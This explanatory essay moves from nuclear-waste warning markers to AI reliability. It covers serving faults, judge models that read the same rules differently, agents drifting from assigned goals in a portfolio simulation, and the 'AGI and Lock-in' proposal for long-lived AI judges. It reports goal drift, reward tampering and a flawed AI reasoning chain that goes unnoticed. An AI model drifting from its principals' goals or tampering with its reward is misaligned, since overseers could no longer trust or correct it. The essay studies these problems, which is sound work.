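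Both marker teams opposed leaving the site unmarked. Team B answered that companies already drilled for oil and mined near WIPP and would not need a monument to attract them. Team A thought it wrong to leave people ignorant of a danger beneath them. It also argued that an unmarked site would not stay hidden, because future scientists could detect so much buried metal and the ground above the excavated salt would sink by at least half a foot. Investigators would then find something strange with no explanation.

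At WIPP, the case for a marker seems stronger than the case for secrecy, especially while people still want oil. Secrecy might work better at a site with nothing nearby worth drilling for, but it would still depend on every future society either not noticing the repository or leaving it alone.

### Renewing the message in every generation

Thomas Sebeok, a specialist in signs and communication at Indiana University, wanted people to keep passing on the warning. *Pandora's Box*, which he wrote for a panel that the US Department of Energy had convened in 1980, describes an annual ritual and a legend retold each year. Only an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, radiation specialists, linguists and other experts would know the truth behind the legend.

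Sebeok, who borrowed the name from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that it was "merely a fancy term for a self-perpetuating committee". He said a government would be the worst body to entrust with the task.

The proposal's strength is that nobody has to write for a reader 10,000 years away. Each generation explains the danger to the next in a language both understand. It can also answer questions and check that the listeners have understood, which is impossible with an inscription on stone.

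The weakness of Sebeok's relay is that the message has to be handed over about 300 times, once per generation, to last ten thousand years. If each handover has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 300 succeed is only about 5%. At 99.9% it rises to 74%, but few institutions have been nearly that reliable. If one handover fails, the next generation may still be able to recover the message from an archive or an inscribed stone, which is a good reason to combine the relay with permanent records.

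The legend is harder to defend. Sebeok accepted that it would lay a "false trail", with most people avoiding the site out of superstition rather than knowledge of radiation. If they stopped believing the legend, they would have no other reason to stay away. Most people would inherit the prohibition without its explanation, and the experts who knew the explanation would have a great deal of power over them. Both Sandia teams insisted on telling the truth, partly because readers who caught one lie might reject the whole message.

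According to Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025), nobody adopted the priesthood or the legend. The idea of renewing the message without the legend has lasted better. Team A's blank space for a new translation depends on such renewal, though the team asked whoever visited to help and did not create an institution to do the work.

### Records, knowledge and memory

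The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran an international programme on how later generations could remember where nuclear waste is and why it is there. Its final report, *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), favours several independent channels, so that the message survives if one fails. Markers, archives, and institutions that keep people aware of the waste can each carry part of the message.

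The approach centers on two collections of documents: a key information file, which is a short account of a waste repository for a wide readership, and a set of essential records, which is a larger selection for people who need to understand the site in detail, for instance to repair it. Periodic reviews let each generation replace words that have become obscure, much as an OAIS archive has to keep up with what its designated community knows.

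This is more practical than a priesthood because it gives archivists and regulators tasks they already know how to do, and it keeps the explanation public. But the channels are only as independent as the organisations behind them, and a collapse that closed the archives could also end the reviews. Stone markers would then be useful because they need no maintenance.

Even the specialists needed help with their own vocabulary, so the NEA compiled a glossary for the programme and warned that other fields might define the same terms differently. The glossary, which the NEA described as "a living document", was soon on its third revision.

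### The repositories in 2026

Finland is closest to needing a message of this kind for spent nuclear fuel. In April, PBS News' *This 1.9 billion-year-old bedrock* (2026) reported that the world's first permanent repository for such fuel, Onkalo, was about to open there. In November, Bass and Kwan still described it as about to begin operations. Its tunnels are more than 400 metres down in rock, and its builders want it to last 100,000 years, ten times the period the WIPP experts had to consider.

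France is at an earlier stage. Under the Cigéo project, the government and its waste agency, Andra, want to bury the country's most dangerous waste 500 metres underground near the village of Bure. Reporterre's *We will not capitulate* (2026) describes a festival that opponents held nearby in August, after 30 years of resistance. The dispute may keep the site in local memory better than an official leaflet could, but it also makes it harder for people to trust a warning from Andra.

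The permanent markers at WIPP are not yet in use because, according to Nightingale, a magazine about information design, they are not yet needed. Team A had wanted to use the decades before closure to test its materials in the desert and its messages on people from many cultures. It imagined that another panel, perhaps in 2030, would compare its own ideas with those of 1992. If the main proposals had changed greatly in forty years, the designers would have good reason to doubt that they would make sense in ten thousand.

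## AI models: unchanged weights or instructions, changed behaviour

Researchers can easily give several AI models the same rules, or run one model thousands of times, and compare the results. Nobody can test the WIPP warnings this way on readers ten thousand years from now.

An AI model works from two encodings, its weights, which in a large language model are billions of numbers, and the text that people give it. Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages in every conversation. An archive can use an ordinary checksum to check whether the weights or the text have changed. But the weights do nothing without an interpreter, which is the serving software that runs them. The running model is in turn the interpreter of the prompt.

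### From a prompt to a reply

A typical chat service produces a reply in four steps:

1. A chat template joins the system prompt and the messages into one text. It adds markers that show who wrote each part and where the model's reply should begin.
2. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number.
3. The hardware combines these numbers with the weights and calculates a probability for every possible next token.
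4. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and goes back to step 3. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

Using the wrong tokeniser produces nonsense, much like reading EBCDIC as ASCII, so somebody notices. Mistakes in the template, settings or arithmetic can be harder to notice because the replies may still be fluent.

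### One question asked a thousand times

At a temperature of zero, a language model should always give the same reply to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test of this with Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers entered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens.

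The 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In total there were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds the resulting 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

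An AI service processes many users' requests together in a batch, and common serving software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. How busy the service is can therefore affect a reply. The resulting rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But every later token depends on the ones before it, so one different choice can change the rest of the text.

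Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then matched. In a separate test on a smaller model, the routines increased the time for 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the routines to SGLang, another serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Even with the routines, a change of hardware or of the underlying software library may alter the arithmetic.

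Most of this variation is probably harmless. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true. The experiment counted different texts but did not check whether their factual claims differed. Variation would matter much more if a model were almost equally likely to answer "approve" or "refuse".

### Serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the replies had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips, which outside engineers saw as a difficulty in itself, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

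From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer conversations. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and the share peaked at 16% on 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. This is the least certain example of unchanged weights, because servers prepared for a new feature may also have run a different version of the model.

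A misconfiguration of the Google chips on 25 August gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and some code contained obvious errors.

The remaining fault arose in choosing the most probable token. Different parts of the calculation used 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and could produce different results for which token that was, so the best token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024. They removed it the following August, believing that they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug in a fast but approximate search for the most probable tokens. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's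 incident log, records that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September.

Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to an exact search and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The faults made Claude less competent, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests they gave it different aims.

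Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in early 2026, to three changes in the product around the model, not to the weights or the software that ran them. One change reduced the default amount of reasoning. Another introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so Claude continued working with little record of why it had made its choices.

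In the third change, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make a wordy model briefer. The line limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between actions to 25 words. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. When the company later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests, it found that this line had affected the quality of the work as well as its length, lowering scores on one test by 3%.

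### Kimi K2 from different providers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies sell access to them. Customers reported that K2 worked better with some providers than with others, especially when making tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as run a search.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the model calls a tool in the same cases, and whether the calls follow the required format. These are some of the results for one version of K2 in November 2025:

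| Service | Replies that called a tool | Calls in a valid format | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

The agreement score needs a baseline because K2 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so chance affected every reply. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, agreement averaged 84% and never fell below 82%. A provider that scores over 80% is therefore almost as close to Moonshot's service as that service is to itself. Twelve of the 14 other services and programs in the comparison scored over 80%.

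A missing tool call is harder to notice than an invalid one, which the receiving program rejects. Judging by the figures, Nebius called a tool in only about 38% of the cases where Moonshot's service did. Someone who asked for the latest price of a product could get a confident answer from a model that had not looked it up.

Some of these differences may come from changes to the weights, because providers can save memory by storing them with fewer bits (quantisation). Moonshot AI's later tests check for damage from this. But Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, attributes a significant share of the odd test scores to providers and users choosing the wrong settings for temperature and related options. Moonshot's service now enforces the correct settings.

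vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives a clearer case, because it follows one failure to its causes. An engineer ran K2 on vLLM, a free serving program, and got 218 valid tool calls from the 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286. The main problem was the chat template. It could add the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, but only if vLLM asked for it. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the options that K2's software explicitly listed, and this one was not on the list. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

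The template also mishandled empty messages. vLLM converted an empty message into a short list, and the template copied the programming notation for that list into the prompt. Some old conversations contained tool calls with labels in the wrong format. The model imitated those labels, and vLLM then discarded the model's calls.

After Moonshot corrected the template, K2 made 1,007 valid calls in 1,325 attempts on vLLM. The correction changed how the software prepared the text without changing the weights. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request did not offer. K2 would make the same mistake on Moonshot's service if an extra program there did not prevent it. Part of the reliability that customers associate with K2 therefore comes from software outside the weights.

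Moonshot draws the same conclusion: "Weights are open. The knowledge to run them correctly must be too." In OAIS terms, the template, settings and tokeniser are representation information for the weights.

### The same rules with a different reader

AI companies write documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, that describe how they want their models to behave. They use these documents in training, often with other models to judge whether a reply complies. How those models interpret a rule then shapes the new model's behaviour.

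Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. They collected replies from 12 models and found that most diverged substantially on over 70,000 of the requests. This is weak evidence of how models interpret fixed rules, because the 12 models came from four companies that train them differently.

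Another part of the study does hold the rules fixed. The researchers gave the complete Model Spec to three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had each assess the same 5,000 replies. Claude flagged 48% of the replies as violations or doubtful cases, Gemini 37% and o3 36%. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Claude and o3 would have agreed on about 51% of the replies if they had flagged them at random at those rates.

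In one of the disputed cases, a parent who planned to teach their children at home asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The reply supplied one. The Model Spec calls for factual accuracy, and the two judges applied this as follows:

- **o3** found that the reply complied, because everything in the curriculum was correct.
- **Claude 4 Sonnet** found a violation, because leaving out two well-established theories on purpose made the curriculum inaccurate as a whole.

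Both readings are reasonable because the Model Spec had not settled whether an omission can be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations and few from carelessness. No judge was consistently stricter than the others. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Claude faulted the refusal on the grounds that the family owned the text, while Gemini judged that it served the user's interests.

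These rates would be lower for everyday requests, since the researchers looked for difficult ones. They also did not measure how often people would disagree about the same replies. Even so, a company that replaced Claude with o3 as its judge would have flagged about a quarter fewer of these replies under the same rules.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five smaller open-weight models judge whether replies in real conversations followed each of 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For a rule that replies should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of cases.

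Counting a case as a disagreement when only one of the five judges dissents sets a low bar. If each judge departed at random from an agreed answer one time in ten, at least one would dissent in about 41% of cases. Rates above 85% are too high for that explanation. The wording of this rule suggests a better one, which is that judges may not know how to apply it to ordinary replies, such as an explanation of how to boil an egg, that harm nobody but don't indicate much about humanity.

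The study calls such readings broad and narrow, after two ways judges interpret legislation. A narrow reading stays close to the text, and a broad one follows the rule's purpose. "Minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. The five models usually leaned towards broad readings, but by different amounts and not for every rule.

A model can also apply the same rule differently within one conversation. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to protect them. Later it let them out because keeping them confined might do more harm.

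Courts limit this kind of variation with precedents, appeals and established principles for reading statutes. He et al. borrowed 12 of these principles and, in each test, told all five AI judges to use the same one. On the five most disputed rules, the judges usually disagreed less than they did without a principle, though some principles did not help with some rules.

Rewriting the rules worked better. The researchers measured disagreement among readers on a scale from 0, when all agree, to 1, when they split evenly. In this test, the readers were 12 versions of a single model, each following a different principle. The original rule, under which replies "must discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, scored 0.265. When the researchers changed the wording to "must not promote or condone", the score fell to 0.027.

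The new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. A strict reader of the original rule would fail instructions for boiling an egg because they do not oppose torture, though they clearly do not promote it. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change of meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that readers can agree on what a rule means and still miss what its author intended.

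### Agents that move away from an intact goal

An agent may work on a task for hours, and the text it works from grows to include everything it reads and does. The original goal stays at the top, word for word. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents for goal drift, which they define as an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time.

The agents managed a portfolio for an imaginary investment firm. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received share prices and bought or sold shares. It also received news stories about more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy investors and employees. These messages put pressure on the agent to pursue a competing goal, but never directly instructed it to change its own.

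To score drift, the researchers measured what fraction of its budget the agent put into stocks that suited its goal, first without the pressure and then with it. The score was the first fraction minus the second, so an agent that put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without the emails and 60% with them scored 0.2. The maximum score is 1. The researchers ran each test with 20 different random selections of messages.

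All four models drifted, and they did so in both directions:

| Goal in the system prompt | Pressure towards | Drift with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profits | Lower emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimise emissions | Higher profits | 0.25 to 0.37 |

A stronger prompt reduced the drift in every case. It told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and to ignore the competing concern completely. With such a prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, in the hardest version of the test.

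In other runs, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, for example until the firm had enough money, and then to return to reducing emissions. The agent had to recognise when the first phase was over and sell its high-emission shares, as the prompt explicitly instructed. The longer it had spent pursuing profit, the more it tended to continue, although the models varied a great deal.

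These results do not show that the agents lost the meaning of their goals. Arike and colleagues studied only behaviour and made no claims about what went on inside the models. At least three other explanations fit:

- The agent may interpret the goal correctly but give it too little weight against recent messages, much as smokers disregard health warnings.
- It may continue the pattern of its own earlier actions. Arike and colleagues found that drift went along with a growing tendency to match patterns as the text became longer.
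- It may be making a sensible guess about what its employer wants. A human manager who received dozens of complaints from investors might also conclude that "maximise profits" had unstated limits.

The effect of the stronger prompt partly supports the last explanation, since that prompt rules out any compromise. It also fits the first, because a more forceful instruction may have more influence. To distinguish lost meaning from weak adherence, researchers could interrupt the agent late in the simulation and have it sort new companies into those that suit its original goal and those that don't. If it sorts them correctly but still buys the wrong shares, it has not lost the meaning.

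The four models, which included GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on the same code and argues that pressure from the surrounding text can still undermine an agent's goals.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents the one loss that nobody could repair later, because retraining a model would not produce the same weights. But a single company owns all the copies, a dependence that LOCKSS avoided by spreading its journals among many libraries. Models with published weights, such as Kimi K2, are better protected because anyone may store a copy.

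Anthropic's promise covers the weights but not the serving software, which would be much harder to keep. Claude ran on three types of chip in 2025, each with its own optimisations, and one of the faults that summer involved a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. An archive that wanted to reproduce a model's behaviour exactly might have to preserve or emulate the serving software, compilers and chips.

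A close reproduction would need less. The archive could store the tokeniser, chat template, recommended settings and system prompt beside the weights. These take up very little space, and the K2 case shows that an error in one of them can change the model's behaviour.

Storing expected outputs would also help, as with old research code. For a model, these would be a large set of requests with the replies it gave when it was current. The archive should run the original model several times and record how much its replies vary, so that later comparisons can allow for ordinary variation. Moonshot already does this for K2, and it publishes only half of its test requests so that providers cannot simply tune their services to pass.

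## Storing a goal as an AI judge: the argument of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman

Someone who has kept an old model's weights, and everything needed to run them, can still ask it questions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that people could likewise preserve a goal by storing a mind that understands it, and that an institution could keep consulting that mind for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The goal might be to keep political decisions democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, or maintain reverence for a particular religion.

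Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument is about what would then be feasible. They say much less about how likely anyone would be to do it, or whether anyone should.

### From a text to a mind

Writing preserves words far better than memory does, but it records only a little of what the writer thought. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which has influenced people for thousands of years. Its authors did not write down enough of their views for anyone to tell from it what they would have thought about moral problems created by new technologies.

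A mind could hold much more. Whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, would let the founders of an institution leave copies of themselves for later generations to question. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to come first, so they focus on artificial minds. Such a mind could discuss the goal and its borderline cases at length with the founders. It could also store a large amount of data about them and use it to predict their views on questions they had never considered.

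The stored mind then acts as a judge, which the institution starts up when a case is unclear, giving it a description of the situation and asking for a ruling. The AI systems that do the institution's daily work do not need to understand the whole goal, as long as they intend to do what the judge would want and ask when they are unsure.

Building such systems requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version would be enough, because the systems need only human-level ability and can be slow and expensive if the institution is powerful enough to keep rival AI out of use. The institution would need that power anyway to stop anyone from overthrowing it.

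### Keeping the judge exact for a billion years

In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Based on a figure for computer memory, Finnveden assumed that each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. His scheme stores several copies of every bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. With three copies, an error becomes permanent only if at least two flip on the same day.

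| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About two million wrong bits in the petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is correct |

Voting among bits doesn't help if an earthquake destroys the machine, so Finnveden also allowed for storage at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and someone replaces a failed site within a day, the chance that at least one is always working is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage. He thought this would be cheap for a few crucial files, such as the minds of the decision-makers.

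Finnveden pointed out that the calculation depends on a civilisation supplying electricity and new hardware throughout. It also assumes that failures at the five sites are independent. A fault that struck all five once in a million years, on average, would strike about a thousand times in a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware faults, and rely on the institution to prevent worldwide disasters and attacks.

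The judge also has to run correctly. A computer can repeat each step of a calculation on separate hardware and continue with the most common result. The hardware needed for each step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a trillion steps to a thousand trillion increases it by only a quarter. This method requires that working hardware always give the same result for the same step, which current AI services do not guarantee.

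### What error correction cannot prevent

Finnveden and colleagues concede that an AI's values could change even if its data is stored perfectly. Error correction can keep the judge's data unchanged and ensure that the machine carries out every step as designed. But a mind that deals with the world must also learn, and learning changes it. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, so a new experience can alter them. If AGI is similar, its values could change without any hardware error.

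Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this as the less certain part of their case. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

The hardest question Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise is how to distinguish drift from a proper response to new information. A goal is made up of concepts, and what they cover can change as people learn more.

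Suppose that someone founded an institution in 2000 to "protect the nine planets". In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, which is more massive than Pluto and also orbits the Sun. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded both. Nothing had happened to Pluto, and the text of the goal was still intact, but there were now several ways to follow it:

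- **Protect nine bodies**, because the founders had Pluto in mind.
- **Protect eight**, because the founders cared about planets and Pluto is not one.
- **Protect at least ten**, because anyone who counts Pluto as a planet should also count Eris.

An AI judge with information about the founders would be more useful here than the text. It could take into account, for example, that they had talked fondly about Pluto or had always deferred to astronomers. But the founders may never have considered the difference between protecting Pluto and protecting planets, in which case the judge would have to make a decision they never made.

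### Ontological crises

A precise mathematical goal can have the same problem, as de Blanc showed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which Finnveden and colleagues cite. An agent plans with a model of the world, called its ontology, which includes every state the world could be in. Its goal is a utility function, which gives each state a number, higher for better states. If the agent adopts a more accurate model with different states, the utility function is still defined over the old ones. The agent cannot tell which outcomes are good until it translates the function into the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

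One of his examples is an agent that has to maintain a certain temperature, which its utility function defines in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

This suggests that error correction may not be enough to preserve a goal. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Jim Buhler asked about AI systems that keep their goals cleanly separate from the rest of their thinking. Finnveden replied that people could then preserve the goals just by storing the file of values with enough error correction. De Blanc's agent has this kind of file, but the file's terms belong to the model that was in use when somebody wrote it. Because the file is separate, nothing the agent learns will update those terms.

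A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal is only a signal may tamper with the signal instead.

His own method builds a map from the new model to the old one. The map gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state. To find the utility of a new state, the agent multiplies each of its probabilities by the utility of the matching old state and adds up the results.

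To find a good map, a program also builds a second one in the opposite direction and adjusts both so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. For example, if the agent translates a new state into an old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match closely. The program measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

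### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The first four columns of figures below are the map that de Blanc's program found. The last two are the resulting utilities for his goal and for a different goal, standing on square 3 of the old corridor.

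| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, only the new right end has any value, so the agent goes there. This is what most people would expect.

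Under the other goal, the new middle square is worth 0.503 × 0 + 0.496 × 1 = 0.496 and new square 4 is worth 1, so the agent goes to square 4. That is right if the programmer wanted the agent to be one step from the right end, but wrong if the programmer wanted it to be two steps from the left end, which is now the middle square. In the old corridor these were the same place, so the programmer had no reason to choose between them, much as the founders in 2000 had no reason to choose between Pluto and planets. The method chooses based on the structure of the two models, which contains no information about what the programmer wanted.

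Even in this tiny example the translation is imperfect. Suppose the agent is on new square 2 and moves right. The new model correctly predicts that it will reach the middle square. If the agent translates its position into the old model, makes the move there and translates back, the result is the middle square with probability 28% and square 4 with probability 72%.

De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt. It works only for a certain class of models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He suggested studying how humans reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

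### Concepts that carry over

Some concepts may survive a change of model better than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a set of observations but explain them with different concepts. They prove that Alice's concept is certain to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's concepts are, if hers meets two conditions:

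- **Redundancy:** each part of the observations is enough on its own to work out the concept.
- **Mediation:** for someone who already knows the concept's value, one part of the observations gives no further information about another.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Each part of the gas has the same temperature, and someone who knows it can learn nothing more about the molecules in one part by examining those in a distant part.

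Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob's concepts must account for everything the parts of the observations have in common, but he could do this crudely by using one whole part as his concept. Alice's concept must therefore be recoverable from any single part.

De Blanc's temperature goal looks safer in this light, if its author defines it by temperature itself and doesn't mention atoms. "Planet" is a harder case, because astronomers on both sides of the 2006 vote could agree about Pluto's size and orbit and still disagree about whether to call it a planet.

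The theorem also has demanding assumptions. The two agents must make the same predictions about the observations and agree on how to divide those observations into parts. A better theory often changes the predictions, as the five-square model does, and many sets of observations have no concept that meets both conditions. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, so an agent would still have to find it and apply it to its goal.

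### Restarting the judge

Finnveden and colleagues' main remedy is to limit how much the judge learns. For each unclear or important decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the judge from its original state, which earlier cases can't have influenced, and gives it only the information it needs. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, the research organisation that also hosts *AGI and Lock-in*, compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

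Storing a goal as an AI judge has an advantage over Sebeok's relay of nuclear waste warnings, where one failed handover can affect all the later ones. A fresh copy of the judge has learned directly from the founders, no matter how many generations have passed.

The longer the judge has been in storage, the more it has to learn before it can rule. A judge stored in 2000 would need a paragraph explaining that Pluto is no longer classified as a planet. A judge stored for a million years might need to learn about unfamiliar sciences, institutions and kinds of beings to understand the question. This learning changes the judge from its original state before it rules. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary information could cause drift, and that different summaries of a complicated situation could lead to different rulings.

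Someone also has to write the briefing. The people or AI systems who know enough about the present to write it will probably be running the institution, and they may care how the judge rules. Even honest briefers can mislead the judge. Suppose they have long used "planet" for the eight larger bodies. If the judge asks whether they are protecting all the planets, they will say yes, and the judge will assume Pluto is safe.

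An OAIS archive explains old data to living readers, who can consult other sources and complain if the explanation makes no sense. The institution has to do the opposite and explain the present to an AI judge from the past, whose only information about the present comes from the institution.

Repeatedly starting and discarding a mind could also be very unethical if the mind is conscious. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to design minds that this would not harm, but they leave the question open.

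### Comparing several verdicts

Finnveden and colleagues would guard against slanted briefings by starting many copies of the judge and giving each a different summary, with the facts and arguments in a different order. The copies could also discuss the case and help decide what to tell further copies.

In the planets case, one copy might hear about Eris first and conclude that there are ten planets, while another might start with the new definition and count eight. Since the order of the facts should not matter, the disagreement shows that the judge's ruling is unreliable. If the copies still can't agree after discussion, the institution can choose an option that is not ideal but is safe on any reading, such as protecting all ten bodies.

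The test does not work if all the copies share a misreading. Five judges who each err independently in 10% of cases would reach a wrong majority verdict in fewer than 1% of cases, but copies of a single judge are not independent. If the original judge wrongly concluded from its talks with the founders that "planets" meant a fixed list rather than a kind of object, every copy will believe the same, and they will agree unanimously however the institution words the briefings. Agreement in a LOCKSS poll is good evidence that a journal is undamaged, but agreement among these judges shows only that they still match the original, which may have misunderstood the founders.

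Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised a similar objection in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*. He imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible from its resources. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a new design that seems twice as efficient. The argument relies on a flaw in the system's reasoning, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. No one notices, because the same flaw is widespread in that civilisation.

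Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many different people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent, open-minded civilisation would usually get things right, at least where there is a well-defined right answer. There may be no such answer about the founders' unstated view of Pluto.

Using judges of several designs would make a shared flaw less likely. But different models often apply the same written rule differently, so an institution with varied judges would have more disputes to settle. It would also have to choose who settles them, and whoever it chose could also be flawed.

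### Letting less-informed copies object

In another check, copies that know little about a case question the copy that has studied it. If a faithful summary of that copy's reasoning convinces them that the copy has broken a rule they never wanted broken, the institution treats this as a sign of drift.

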